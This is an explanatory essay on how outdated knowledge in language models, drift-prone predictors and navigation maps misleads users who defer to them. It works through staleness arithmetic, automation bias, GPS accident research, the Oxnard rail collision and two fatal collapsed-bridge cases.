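# Outdated Knowledge in Deployed AI Systems and the Users Who Rely on It

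## What it means for a model to be out of date and for a user to rely on it

Many automated systems answer questions about the world from stored information, without checking the world itself. A navigation app reads a stored map, and a chatbot draws on text that its developer collected months or years earlier. This stored information is the system's world model, and the world keeps changing after the model is made. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of how recent language models' knowledge is, gives the example of a model that is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and answers "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025". That was true until he died on 21 March of that year.

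A record is stale, or out of date, if it was true when it was made but is false now. Other defects also lead to wrong answers and are easy to confuse with staleness. Suppose a directory lists a night pharmacy on Mill Street. If the pharmacy closed last spring, the entry is stale. If a new one has opened round the corner but isn't listed, the directory has missing data. If a clerk typed the wrong house number when creating the entry, that is an original error. A language model can also output the name and address of a pharmacy that never existed, because the words follow a common pattern. This is invention, which researchers call hallucination.

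Clerical errors and outdated records need different remedies. A careful check when a record is entered catches a clerk's mistake, but a record that will later go out of date still passes. Finding the outdated record requires checking it again later.

Stale and missing data often occur together. When a pharmacy moves, a model may have the old address and lack the new one. The old address does more harm, because a user can see when an address is missing but can easily mistake an old one for the current one. Pęzik and colleagues saw something similar when they asked Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The model applied older, laxer American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had adopted 15 µg/dL as a limit in February 2024. The example is imperfect, since a European limit does not repeal an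 American rule. But because the model could answer from the older thresholds, its response had no visible gap where the newer limit was missing.

### How a map, a database and a trained model freeze the world

A map shows the world as it was on the date of its survey. Each record in a database has its own date, even if nobody wrote it down. A language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

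Language models are also harder to correct. An editor can fix one road on a map or one row in a table and leave the rest alone, but a language model's information about George Foreman is spread across billions of numerical weights. Pęzik and colleagues point out that further training on new text can damage what a model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore tend to release a new model instead of correcting the old one, and the old one often stays in service. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* overview, from September 2026, compares four of the company's models. Three had cutoffs in 2026, but the cheapest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a cutoff of February 2025, nineteen months before the overview.

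A model's knowledge usually has no sharp cutoff. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has an official cutoff of 30 April 2026, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the web crawl ended in about May and the latest data of any kind dates from 6 August. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the boundary by testing models without access to documents. It used 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all on financial facts that became public in that month. Li, Wan and colleagues fitted a high level, a straight decline and a low level to each model's monthly accuracy, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary. For Astra, that was June 2026.

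In their test, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached the low level in June 2026, the month Anthropic gives as the model's cutoff. Anthropic defines its "reliable" cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", but on these questions accuracy had been falling for months by then. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for months afterwards, so the last stretch before any cutoff is thinly covered. The questions concern only Chinese and American finance, and even within that field the edge of the model's knowledge varied by topic, from March 2026 for market movements to August for economic policy.

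Asking a model for its cutoff does not reliably establish the date. OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, but the model gave September 2021 when asked, and Pęzik and colleagues measured September 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as a strict upper bound on the cutoff, because most developers do not change a model's weights after release. That bound is firm for a model whose weights anyone can download, but less so for one available only through the vendor's service.

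### Concept drift and covariate shift

Some systems store a relation and no individual facts at all. A hospital risk model, for instance, takes a patient's features, written x, and predicts an outcome, written y. The joint distribution of the two splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) · P(x)

P(x) describes which cases turn up, and P(y|x) describes what tends to happen to a case of a given kind. Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in P(y|x) over time. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) alone. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions count any change in the joint distribution as concept drift and call a change in P(y|x) "real" drift. The narrow sense matches staleness, because what the model learned was true and no longer is.

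Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, illustrate concept drift with a model that predicts illness from symptoms. When a new strain appears, the same fever and cough point to a different disease. For covariate shift, Barboza and colleagues describe a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days. Its accuracy may collapse in snow, although what counts as a car has not changed. Covariate shift is therefore more like missing data than outdated knowledge.

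A change in P(y|x) does not prove that the underlying mechanism has changed, however. Barboza and colleagues work through a case in which the sickest patients are both the most likely to receive a treatment and the least likely to recover. If the model has no measure of severity, a change in the mix of mild and severe cases will change the recovery rate among treated patients, even though the drug works exactly as it did before. A hospital could correctly detect this change and still wrongly conclude that the drug was failing.

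Covariate shift is also easier to notice. Anyone can compare this month's patients with last year's as soon as they arrive. A change in P(y|x) can be seen only once outcomes are known, which is why, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes, detecting it typically requires labelled data. Drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when a model's errors increase, mostly have to wait for those outcomes.

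Drift also varies in timing, which *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) illustrates with payment fraud. In sudden drift, a policy change brings new fraud tactics overnight and the detection model fails at once. In gradual drift, fraudsters adapt over months and the model worsens too slowly for anyone to notice on a given day. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that the first few cases of a new pattern look like random noise, which makes the early signs hard to recognize. In recurring drift, an old pattern returns, as fraud does each year around Black Friday.

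Not everyone counts recurring change as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as an unforeseeable change, so seasonal changes in temperature are part of the concept the model learns. The distinction matters to people who maintain a system, because a model can from the start include a change that comes every November, and leaving it out is closer to an original error than to staleness.

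### How fast a record ages

The simplest model of ageing assumes that changes arrive at random and at a steady rate. Say that facts of some kind change at rate λ per year. In any short interval dt, a fact that still holds then has a chance λ dt of changing, however long it has already held. Write S(t) for the probability that a fact has lasted t years unchanged. Then dS/dt = −λS with S(0) = 1, which gives S(t) = e^(−λt). A record of age t is out of date with probability

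1 − e^(−λt)

If λ = 0.02, about one fact in fifty changes each year. The probability that a record is stale is then about 0.15% after 28 days (λt = 0.0015) and about 16.5% after nine years (λt = 0.18). In a database of 10,000 such records, about 15 would be stale after 28 days and about 1,650 after nine years. The age t has to run from the last time somebody confirmed the fact, so a map that a publisher releases today from a three-year-old survey is three years old.

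Small probabilities also add up when one answer depends on many records. A route that relies on 100 independent records, each 28 days old, has about a 14% chance of including at least one that is stale, a little below the chance that a single nine-year-old record is stale.

*A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) uses the same curve, e^(−λt), to describe one way an old business procedure fades out while a new one takes over. But a constant rate is misleading in several ways for describing individual facts.

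An average rate of change hides differences between facts. If 98% of the records in a database never change and the other 2% change about once a year, the average is 0.02 changes per record per year. After 28 days, about 0.15% of the records are stale, the same share as if every record changed at the average rate. After nine years, however, the share is 2% instead of 16.5%, because only the volatile records could go stale and nearly all of them have. A person who consults one of those volatile records after 28 days has about a 7% chance of finding it stale, some fifty times the average.

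The formula also does not account for reversals. If a road closes at a rate of 0.02 per year and reopens after three months on average, the chance that a map wrongly shows it open levels off at about 0.5% instead of climbing to 16.5%. Changes also cluster. A flood can close forty roads in a night, so a rate that is right on average over decades is badly wrong in the week when people most need the map. Some changes, such as the end of a term of office, are scheduled in advance, and a rate is the wrong tool for predicting them.

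### Deference and automation bias

Outdated knowledge does no harm until someone acts on it. Deference is acting on a system's output without checking it against other evidence. It may be wise or foolish in a given case, and people defer to clocks and timetables all day, mostly to their benefit. Automation bias is a disposition towards error. It is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system fails to report.

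The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues divided the mistakes people make when relying on automation into commission errors, in which a person gives up a correct judgement for an incorrect automated cue, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the automation did not flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) adopts these terms. Outdated knowledge can cause both kinds of error. A pharmacist whose software predates a new safety warning may dispense a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared, and may also refuse a safe one because the software still shows a warning that regulators have withdrawn.

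Automation bias is harder to establish after the fact than deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists who work with AI, describes a measure that counts only cases in which a person first judged correctly and then accepted the system's wrong output instead. This requires a record of the first judgement, which laboratories can collect but which rarely exists after a road accident. Investigators can therefore use an accident file to establish that a driver followed the suggested route, but usually not that the driver had recognised it was wrong.

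People defer partly because their attention is limited. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained both complacency and bias by how people divide their attention among tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that users may overlook signs of an error or rate the system above their own judgement. People seem to defer to human experts too. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which the medical-imaging audit describes, clinicians did no better or worse when the same wrong advice was attributed to a human expert instead of an AI.

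Reliability makes the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of American military cadets with the general public, cites Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Outdated knowledge is close to the worst case for this, because a system that starts out current gives a long run of right answers, and users are in the habit of not checking by the time the wrong ones come. Language models also give fluent explanations, which make their advice seem more credible, and a chatbot's sentence based on three-year-old text reads exactly like one based on text from last week.

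### The chain that leads to harm

A stale record leads to harm only through a series of steps. Take the pharmacy again:

1. The world changes. The pharmacy on Mill Street shuts in April.
2. The record does not. The owner tells the landlord and the health authority, and neither tells the directory. The correction path, meaning the steps by which a report of a change reaches the record, breaks before it starts.
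3. The system presents the record as current. The app shows the address and opening hours just as it shows every other entry, with no date.
4. The user does not check. A parent with a feverish child could telephone first, and at two in the morning does not.
5. Nothing in the surroundings stops them. No sign along the road mentions the closure, and the dark shopfront comes an hour too late.

A break at any step prevents the harm, so the probability of harm is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities. Suppose, using made-up figures for the later steps, that the app never shows dates, 90% of users do not check, and the surroundings fail to stop 5% of those cases. There would then be about 70 harmful uses per million at a staleness of 0.15% and about 7,400 at 16.5%.

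The steps are not independent, though, so multiplying their separate averages can understate the risk. Users check a system less often when it has usually been right. A check may also rely on the same outdated source. For example, if the parent calls a hospital night desk and the nurse looks in the same directory, the nurse will confirm the mistake.

### When deference is reasonable

Checking also has drawbacks. Research on human factors distinguishes misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is ignoring it when it would have helped. Disuse often follows false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) states the standard view that trust should match the aid's actual reliability.

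As a rough rule, checking a record is worthwhile when pL is greater than c, where p is the probability that the record is stale, L is the loss from acting on it if it is, and c is the effort of a check that would always catch the problem. For a record 28 days old with λ = 0.02, a one-minute check is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about eleven hours. For a nine-year-old record, the threshold falls to about six minutes. So relying on a record without checking is reasonable when it is fresh and the fact rarely changes, or when a mistake would be minor and easy to undo, but much less so when the record is old and a life is at stake.

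This is a fair defence of many people who did not check, but it assumes the user knows p. Users learn from experience how reliable an app is on average, but very little about the entry on the screen, which may be one of the few volatile ones. A recency signal showing when somebody made the record or last confirmed it would help. Without one, the parent on the way to Mill Street and somebody consulting an entry from yesterday have the same reasons to trust what they see, so it is hard to call one careless and the other sensible.

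If a thousand families a year look up the pharmacy, one telephone call from the directory's operator replaces a thousand calls from them. For the operator, the rule becomes npL > c, where n is the number of people who will rely on the record before the next check. An hour-long check can easily be worthwhile for the operator even if no single user would have reason to spend a minute on it.

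## What records of satellite navigation accidents show about outdated maps

To apply that rule, a driver or a map company would need to know roughly how often outdated maps lead to harm. For *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues asked several police departments and national agencies, including the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), for an official count of serious incidents linked to satellite navigation, but found none.

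They then turned to a method from public health, where researchers use newspapers to study rare events that official statistics don't separate out, such as collisions between wheelchairs and motor vehicles.

### A collection of news reports

Lin and colleagues searched the LexisNexis news database for English-language stories from 2010 onwards. They refined their keywords until about 41% of the results were relevant, which gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read them all and discarded opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event, leaving 158 articles, each about a different incident. Almost all (97%) came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

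Two coders with degrees in both geography and computer science then classified each incident by its type, its seriousness and the technical failure behind it. To check that they were applying the categories in the same way, both coded the same 40 articles and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of articles on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 across the categories and was 0.79 for the technical cause. If chance would give 30% agreement, for instance, a kappa of 0.79 means the coders agreed on about 85% of articles. This level of agreement is good enough for broad patterns, but after this check each coder worked through the remaining articles alone.

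The 158 incidents killed 52 people, including two children. Ninety of the incidents (57%) were crashes, and 51 of those involved a single vehicle. In another 31 incidents people got stuck or stranded, and in 25 they made long detours, including skiers bound for the La Plagne resort who ended up 715 km away in a town called Plagne.

Of the crashes in the news reports, 57% involved a single vehicle, compared with 15% in a sample of police-reported crashes of all kinds in the United States. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges made up 42% of the crashes in the news reports and less than 2% of the police sample. This fits the idea that devices were sending drivers down roads too narrow or too low for their vehicles. But some of the difference may come from what newspapers choose to print, because a lorry stuck under a bridge is more newsworthy than a rear-end collision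 at a traffic light.

Newspapers also favour deadly incidents, as Lin and colleagues point out, so the share of incidents with deaths (28%) is probably too high as an estimate for navigation incidents in general. But the collection misses accidents in which a driver dies alone and nobody knows that a device was guiding the car, which biases the share downwards. Lin and colleagues could not say how large either effect was.

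Drivers from outside the area were involved in 78% of the incidents for which the coders could tell, but they could not tell in 37% of cases. The figure therefore covers only about 100 incidents. It also doesn't establish how much riskier it is to drive in an unfamiliar place, because people use navigation more when they are away from home. If s is the share of guided trips that non-locals make, their risk per trip relative to that of locals is

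(0.78 / 0.22) × (1 − s) / s

Non-locals' risk is about 3.5 times that of locals if they make half of all guided trips, but about 0.4 times that of locals if they make 90% of them. Lin and colleagues had no figure for the share of guided trips made by non-locals.

### How many of the failures were outdated records

The coders identified a technical cause in 120 of the 158 incidents. The table lists these causes. Its last column applies the definition of staleness to each cause and was not part of the original coding.

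| Technical cause | Incidents | Could a stale record be responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect road attributes, of which: | 64 | |
| – road surface, width and other physical features | 30 | Sometimes, after roadworks or decay |
| – clearance height | 17 | Sometimes, after resurfacing or rebuilding |
| – traffic rules | 5 | Yes, if the rule changed |
| – temporary blockage | 3 | Yes, almost by definition |
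| – ferry line treated as a road | 3 | Unlikely |
| – national border, private area or bridge limit | 6 | Sometimes |
| Instructions or display | 18 | No |
| Unsuitable or unclear choice of route | 18 | No |
| Confusion between places with similar names | 8 | No |
| Place name linked to the wrong coordinates | 7 | Sometimes |
| Missing or incorrect objects on the map | 5 | Sometimes |

Missing or incorrect attributes played a part in 64 incidents, or 53% of those with a coded cause. This category covers several different failures. When a lorry hits a low bridge, the map may never have included the bridge's height, or somebody may have entered it wrongly. The height may also be out of date because a road crew has laid new asphalt under the bridge since the last survey. Or the map may have been right and the app may have treated the lorry as a car. Lin and colleagues did not separate these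 cases, and a newspaper report would rarely contain enough detail to do so.

The study therefore sets only very loose limits on how many incidents outdated data caused. Its role is close to certain only in the three temporary blockages. If every faulty attribute, map object and set of coordinates had once been correct, outdated data would account for 76 incidents. Its share of the 120 incidents could be anywhere from about 3% to 63%. Even the figure of three is uncertain, because one person sorted the attribute failures into types and no second coder checked the result.

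The true figure is probably nearer the low end. Lin and colleagues interpret the attribute failures mainly as gaps, with map companies adding roads faster than the details needed to route people safely. In one of their cases, a British family spent four days stranded on an unsealed Australian road after torrential rain. The map showed the road in the right place, but the device had no information about mud. Distraction also played a part in 21 of the deadly incidents, almost half. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, which a map update would not have prevented.

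In everyday driving, however, outdated map data was one of drivers' main sources of frustration, according to a 2012 study by Brown and Laurier that Lin and colleagues cite. This is compatible with the accident records, because a closed road usually delays a driver by only a few minutes and newspapers don't report it. Deaths from clearly outdated maps do happen, as at the Snow Creek and Ramganga bridges, which Google Maps showed as open after they had collapsed. But such deaths require a road that ends in a drop, with nothing to stop the car.

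### The Oxnard collision and the missing level crossings

Some accidents happen because a map never included a hazard. In three of the incidents that Lin and colleagues collected, a person drove along a railway track that ran beside a road. The researchers suspect map matching, in which a device corrects for slight errors in satellite positions by moving the car's position to the nearest road on its map. If the car is on a track beside the road, the screen may show it on the road, and a driver in the dark has little reason to doubt the screen. Fortune (2015) described three similar collisions, two on New York's Metro-North line in 2008 and one with a Caltrain train in 2014. Witnesses and survivors said the drivers had followed GPS instructions onto the tracks.

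The NTSB investigated one such accident in Oxnard, California, and described it in its *Safety Recommendation* (2016). Before dawn on 24 February 2015, a truck driver was looking for East Fifth Street, which runs parallel to a railway line and is only 57 feet (17 metres) from the level crossing. The driver turned onto the track instead, and the truck got stuck. A commuter train hit it at 5:44 a.m., and all four coach cars derailed. The train's engineer died and 32 other people on board were injured.

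The driver was using a phone app along with handwritten directions from his employer. The app had no data on level crossings, so it did not show the one just before the turn. The board named the driver's acute fatigue and unfamiliarity with the area as the probable cause, but it also concluded that he would have been less likely to misread what he saw if the app had shown the crossing.

Updating the app's map more often would not have helped, because each new version would also have left out the crossings. The railways and the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates them, knew where the crossings were. In December 2016 the board therefore issued recommendation H-16-15, which asked 14 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to add crossing data, such as the data the regulator was preparing.

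In July 2015, Fortune reported that Google was the first company to agree to build in crossing warnings. Four years later, Mintz (2019) reported in *Tech companies ignore pleas on rail safety* that none of the three companies had added the crossings. According to TechSpot's *Tech companies are ignoring pleas to add railroad crossings to digital maps*, Google told the board in 2017 that it faced a "balancing act" between adding features and "overcrowding" the map.

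This argument has some merit against alerts at every crossing, but less against having the data at all. The United States has hundreds of thousands of crossings, and most alerts would reach drivers who were in no danger of turning onto the track. People learn to ignore warnings that rarely matter, which is also why Lin and colleagues dismiss blanket reminders to watch the road as ineffective. With the data, an app could warn drivers only when a turn lies close to a track, as the turn at Oxnard did. Garmin and TomTom both told reporters that their products included crossings.

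Waze, a navigation app that Google owns, also added crossing alerts. The Long Island Rail Road, which worked with Waze on them, said in a statement from its parent agency, the MTA, that it had "virtually eliminated" wrong turns onto its tracks. The statement gives no figures, and the railroad made other safety improvements at its crossings at the same time, so it's hard to know how much the alerts contributed.

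Progress on the recommendation has been slow. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2019) noted that the board had closed it for only two of the 14 organisations. Homendy (2023), the board's chair, closed it for OpenStreetMap US, part of a volunteer mapping project. According to the NTSB's *Testimony before the Railroads, Pipelines, and Hazardous Materials Subcommittee*, it was still open for 10 of the 14 in January 2024. In the NTSB's *Oral Testimony on Transportation and Infrastructure*, the chair named Google, Apple and Microsoft among those that had not acted. 9to5Google's undated *Google Maps starts showing railroad crossing alerts during navigation* describes a banner reading "Expect Delays" that Google was gradually introducing, without announcement, for drivers near a crossing. That wording is about waiting for a train, so a tired driver might not take it as a warning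 about where to turn.

Crossing data, like other map data, can become outdated after it is added. Homendy closed the recommendation for OpenStreetMap US because its contributors had set up a systematic effort to maintain the data, using field surveys, street-level photographs and public records. Waze's *Manage railroad crossing alerts* explains that the app's crossings come from reports by partners and map editors, so a crossing that nobody has reported may be missing. A driver who is used to the alerts could then make an omission error by assuming that no alert means no crossing.

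### The missing count of guided trips

Many incidents are still known only through news reports. In June 2026 a 70-year-old woman drove onto railway tracks in Seattle. Carscoops' *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks* (2026) attributes this to her navigation device, while Al Bawaba's *GPS malfunction?* (2026) poses the cause as a question. To classify the accident, an investigator would need the route the device gave, the map data it used and the date that data was last confirmed.

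Official statistics on crossings are much better, but they don't separate drivers who were following an app from everyone else. According to the NTSB's written testimony from January 2024, 272 people died in collisions at American level crossings in 2022, and the collision rate rose 34%, from 2.811 per million train miles in 2013 to 3.758 in 2022. Because the rate accounts for train traffic, the increase can't simply be the result of more trains running.

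For outdated maps, the equivalent rate would be

risk per guided trip = accidents caused by a stale record / guided trips

These sources do not provide the numerator or the denominator of the accident rate. The numerator is somewhere between 3 and 76 in the incidents that Lin and colleagues collected, and they did not know what share of all such incidents they had found. They had no count of guided trips for the denominator. Fifty-two deaths would be an alarming total for a million guided trips but a tiny one for a hundred billion. Lin and colleagues also note that navigation has probably saved many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency help, so a fair assessment would need the accident rate on comparable trips without it.

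Even a count of all guided trips wouldn't show how often outdated maps misdirect drivers, or how often those drivers notice in time. Most trips never use an outdated record, and most drivers who reach a closed road probably see the barrier and turn round. Accident reports cover only the cases in which every safeguard failed, so they can't show how often a safeguard worked. The companies that run the apps are better placed to find out. A company that logs its routes could take a road that closed in March but still appeared open on its map in June, and count how many drivers it sent there in between and how many turned back.

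## Two collapsed bridges that Google Maps showed as open

Newspaper reports rarely make clear whether a map had gone out of date or had been wrong from the start, but they do for the bridge over Snow Creek in Hickory, North Carolina. The bridge carried 24th Street Place Northeast, a private road, until a storm washed it out in July 2013, and nobody rebuilt it. On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson, a 47-year-old father of two, drove off the edge on his way home from his daughter's birthday party and drowned.

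Paxson's widow, Alicia, sued Google and the alleged owners of the bridge a year later. Most of what the public knows about the map comes from the allegations in her complaint, which Google neither confirmed nor denied in its public statements.

### Three years of reports

The complaint alleges that Google Maps directed drivers over the missing bridge every year from 2014 to 2023. The lawyers make this claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes without direct knowledge. They have emails as firmer evidence from 2020 onwards.

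On 22 September 2020, a Hickory resident used Google Maps' "Suggest an edit" feature, which lets any user propose a correction, to report that the bridge had washed away. Google emailed her that the report was in review. She reported it again on 11 November. According to McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), she warned that GPS was sending people down the road, which was especially dangerous for emergency vehicles. She received an automatic reply saying she would be notified "once the changes are published". The complaint alleges that Google acted on neither report, and that other people had also warned the company, at least one of whom enclosed a news article.

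Paxson died two years and eight days after the first report. On 10 October 2022 the family's lawyers used the same feature to report both the collapse and the death. In its reply, which the complaint reproduces, Google appears to say that an update to the street "has been published". Yet on 6 April 2023 the app still offered the route over the bridge from the party to the Paxsons' home. Google may have accepted some small change to the street's entry without marking the road as closed.

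The route disappeared only after the family sued on 19 September 2023. SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, found the app still recommending the road on a Thursday afternoon after the filing. By 5 p.m. the problem seemed to be gone, according to the copy of SFGATE's article on Hiru News. Google did not answer SFGATE's questions about the earlier reports.

If that account is right, Google took at most a few hours to remove the road once someone there decided to. The three years before that passed at the review stage. Outsiders can't tell whether a person ever read the reports from 2020, whether software rejected them, or whether a reviewer wanted proof and never looked for it.

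Google has good reasons to review reports before acting on them. Residents who dislike through traffic have a motive to report false closures, which could send an ambulance on a longer route. But a report of a collapsed bridge is worth checking even if many such reports are false. If half of them are true and a check costs $50 of a reviewer's time, the operator's rule for checking a record, npL > c, makes the check worthwhile when nL, the expected loss across all the drivers the app would send there, is more than $100. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a typical order of magnitude in American safety regulation, a combined risk above one death in 100,000 is enough. Many suggested edits presumably concern details such as opening hours, so giving them all the same priority would delay checks on reports of danger.

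### What Paxson could have noticed

Paxson was probably following Google Maps, but this is unproven. Soon after the crash, the family's lawyer, Robert Zimmerman, told WSOC-TV (2022) only that he believed Paxson had been using GPS, and divers were still searching the creek for his phone. The complaint, filed a year later, still claims only on "information and belief" that he looked up the way home on Google Maps. Zimmerman also said that "some apps" showed the road as usable, so another app could have misled Paxson. However, Paxson had never been to the house before and Google Maps is known to have offered this route, which supports the family's account.

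He did have one clue. He had driven his daughters to the party earlier that day, and he must have taken another road, because nobody could cross the creek on 24th Street Place. But people often go home a different way when an app recommends it, and neighbours told the family that 24th Street Place was the quickest way out. The app may even have made it look attractive, because a road without cars shows no congestion.

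The road itself gave little warning. WCNC Charlotte's *Father of 2 killed in crash on 'bridge to nowhere,' troopers say* mentions a sign a few blocks away reading "state maintenance ends here", which would make a driver expect potholes. At 11 p.m. it was raining and there were no street lights. A driver travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs about 54 m to stop, 23 m before the brakes act and 31 m afterwards. Dipped headlights light perhaps 60 m of road, so the driver would have less than half a second to recognise a hole, which reflects no light. Paxson may have been driving more slowly, and his lawyers say that he was driving cautiously.

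A barrier with reflectors would have been visible from much further away. WSOC-TV reported that barriers kept cars out of the creek in 2014. State troopers said vandals had reportedly removed them since, and *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge* (Schoenbaum, 2023) also cites the troopers as saying there were no barriers or warning signs when they found the truck. Daylight also helped drivers avoid the drop. A family friend had driven up to the edge several times, always by day, and had stopped.

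The map was as wrong in 2014 as it was in 2022, so the missing barriers explain much of why Paxson died when he did. But the map still mattered, because he would probably have gone home the way he had come if the app had not suggested the road.

### Inferring a closure from missing traffic

The complaint also accuses Google of failing to use traffic data to discover that no drivers had crossed the bridge since 2013, and of failing to investigate why. This allegation does not depend on anyone having reported the collapse. Navigation companies do use phone movements, among other methods, to detect changes to roads. Whether Google could have detected this collapse that way depends on how much traffic it could expect to see on the bridge.

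Let r be the number of crossings per month that the company would observe if the bridge were open. If they arrive at random, the probability of observing none in T months on an open bridge is e^(−rT), the same curve that describes the ageing of records. On a closed bridge the probability is 1. By Bayes' rule, then,

odds that the bridge is closed = prior odds × e^(rT)

If the prior odds that the bridge is closed are 1 to 1,000 and the company expects one observable crossing a month when it is open, the probability of closure is only about 2% after three months without a crossing. It rises to about 29% after six months and over 99% after a year. Even if the company expected one observable crossing a year, the probability would have reached about 90% by the night of the crash.

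By this calculation, nine years is ample even for a quiet road, provided the company knows r. For this bridge, it would have needed records from before July 2013, when fewer people carried phones that reported their location. Without those records, an empty road might be one that nobody uses. The company must also count crossings of the creek itself, because residents kept driving on 24th Street Place on both sides of the gap, and a count for the whole street would have looked normal.

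A better test uses the app's own directions. If 80% of drivers whom the app sends over an open bridge cross it, while the rest stop early or choose another way, the chance that ten in a row don't cross is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. This assumes the drivers act independently, so ten trips by one resident who always ignores the app wouldn't be good evidence of a closure. The test requires no traffic history, and the company has to wait only for ten drivers, not for years. If the family is right that the app kept sending people to the creek, Google may have had this evidence as well.

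None of this establishes that Google kept such data for this street, and the complaint doesn't explain how the inference would have worked. A lawsuit could show whether Google had the data, because the plaintiff can demand internal records before trial. Even if the data weren't conclusive enough to close the road automatically, a suspicious gap in traffic could have moved the resident's report to the front of the queue.

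### The lawsuit and the owners of the road

The family filed the case in Wake County Superior Court as *A. Paxson v. Google, LLC, Tarde, LLC, et al.* (No. 23CV026335-910), according to *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a statement by the family's law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky. The other defendants are Google's parent company, Alphabet; a second local company, Hinckley Gauvain; and a Hickory businessman.

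The family argues that Google had a duty to keep its maps accurate, review reports promptly and correct the route once it knew of the danger. They also fault Google for not warning drivers that it was slow to respond to reports. They claim the landowners failed to repair, inspect, light or barricade the bridge.

Uncertainty about who owned the road complicates that second claim. WCNC Charlotte found a property deed linking the road to a partnership that dissolved in 1994. The state transportation department said it had no authority over a private road, and the county said that counties in North Carolina do not maintain roads. A congressman's office asked the federal disaster agency for money in 2013 and 2016, without success. The complaint alleges that the local defendants "owned, controlled, and/or were otherwise responsible for" the bridge or the land, wording that allows several ways of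 proving the connection.

The driver's conduct matters more in North Carolina than in most American states, because its rule of contributory negligence means an injured person who was even slightly careless can lose an ordinary negligence claim. The rule does not bar claims for gross negligence or for wilful and wanton conduct, which means consciously disregarding other people's safety. The family alleges all three, and the two emails it cites from 2020 are the main evidence that Google knew about the collapse. If nobody who could act on the reports saw them, Google could argue that it was disorganised but did not consciously disregard anyone's safety.

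Google's spokesman, José Castañeda, expressed "the deepest sympathies for the Paxson family". He added that the company aims to "provide accurate routing information in Maps" and was reviewing the lawsuit (Gilbert, 2023, *Google Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Hickory Widow*). Press coverage of the case stops in the autumn of 2023, with no report of a ruling, a settlement or a trial.

### The Ramganga bridge

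Two years after Paxson's death, three men on their way to a wedding died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car fell from a damaged bridge into the Ramganga river. Villagers found them on Sunday 24 November 2024. Police said the driver had been following Google Maps. Ashutosh Shivam, a local police officer, told reporters that floods earlier that year had brought down the front part of the bridge, and that "this change had not been updated in the system". Deccan Herald also quotes him as saying that the approach had no safety barriers or warning signs.

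The first reports conflict on many details, including the time of the crash. NewsDrum's early report, *UP*, puts it at about 10 a.m. on Sunday, while The Express Tribune's *Three killed after Google Maps guides car off unfinished bridge in India* (2024) puts it at 2:30 p.m. on Saturday. SAYS's *3 Die After GPS Leads Car Off Incomplete Bridge In India*, which relies on the Times of India, says the crash happened in the dark and villagers noticed the car early on Sunday. This version is the most plausible, since the police may at first have given the time they learned of the crash.

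The direction of travel affects what the driver could have seen. NewsDrum reports that the men were driving from Bareilly towards Dataganj, but Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate* says they were going the other way, from Dataganj to Faridpur. Gulf News' *Google Maps drives three to their death in India* reports that floods had washed away the approach on the Faridpur side, which fits the second version better. A car from Dataganj would have driven onto a sound bridge and crossed most of the river before the road ended, so at night the driver would have had even less warning than Paxson.

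Reports also disagree about how long the map had been wrong. Police dated the flood damage to 2024 and The Express Tribune to 2022. *Google Maps removes route over damaged bridge after causing three deaths* (Pandey, 2024) gives September 2003, which is probably a misprint. Several outlets call the bridge "under construction" or "incomplete", so it may never have opened, in which case the map was wrong from the start. However, Pandey reports that vehicles stopped using the bridge after the damage, so people had evidently been driving over it. The map was therefore most likely correct at first and then out of date for between a few months and two years.

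The public works department had apparently known about the danger. An official told Pandey that the department had put up a small wall, which "some people" then broke. This is compatible with Shivam's statement that there was no barrier that night.

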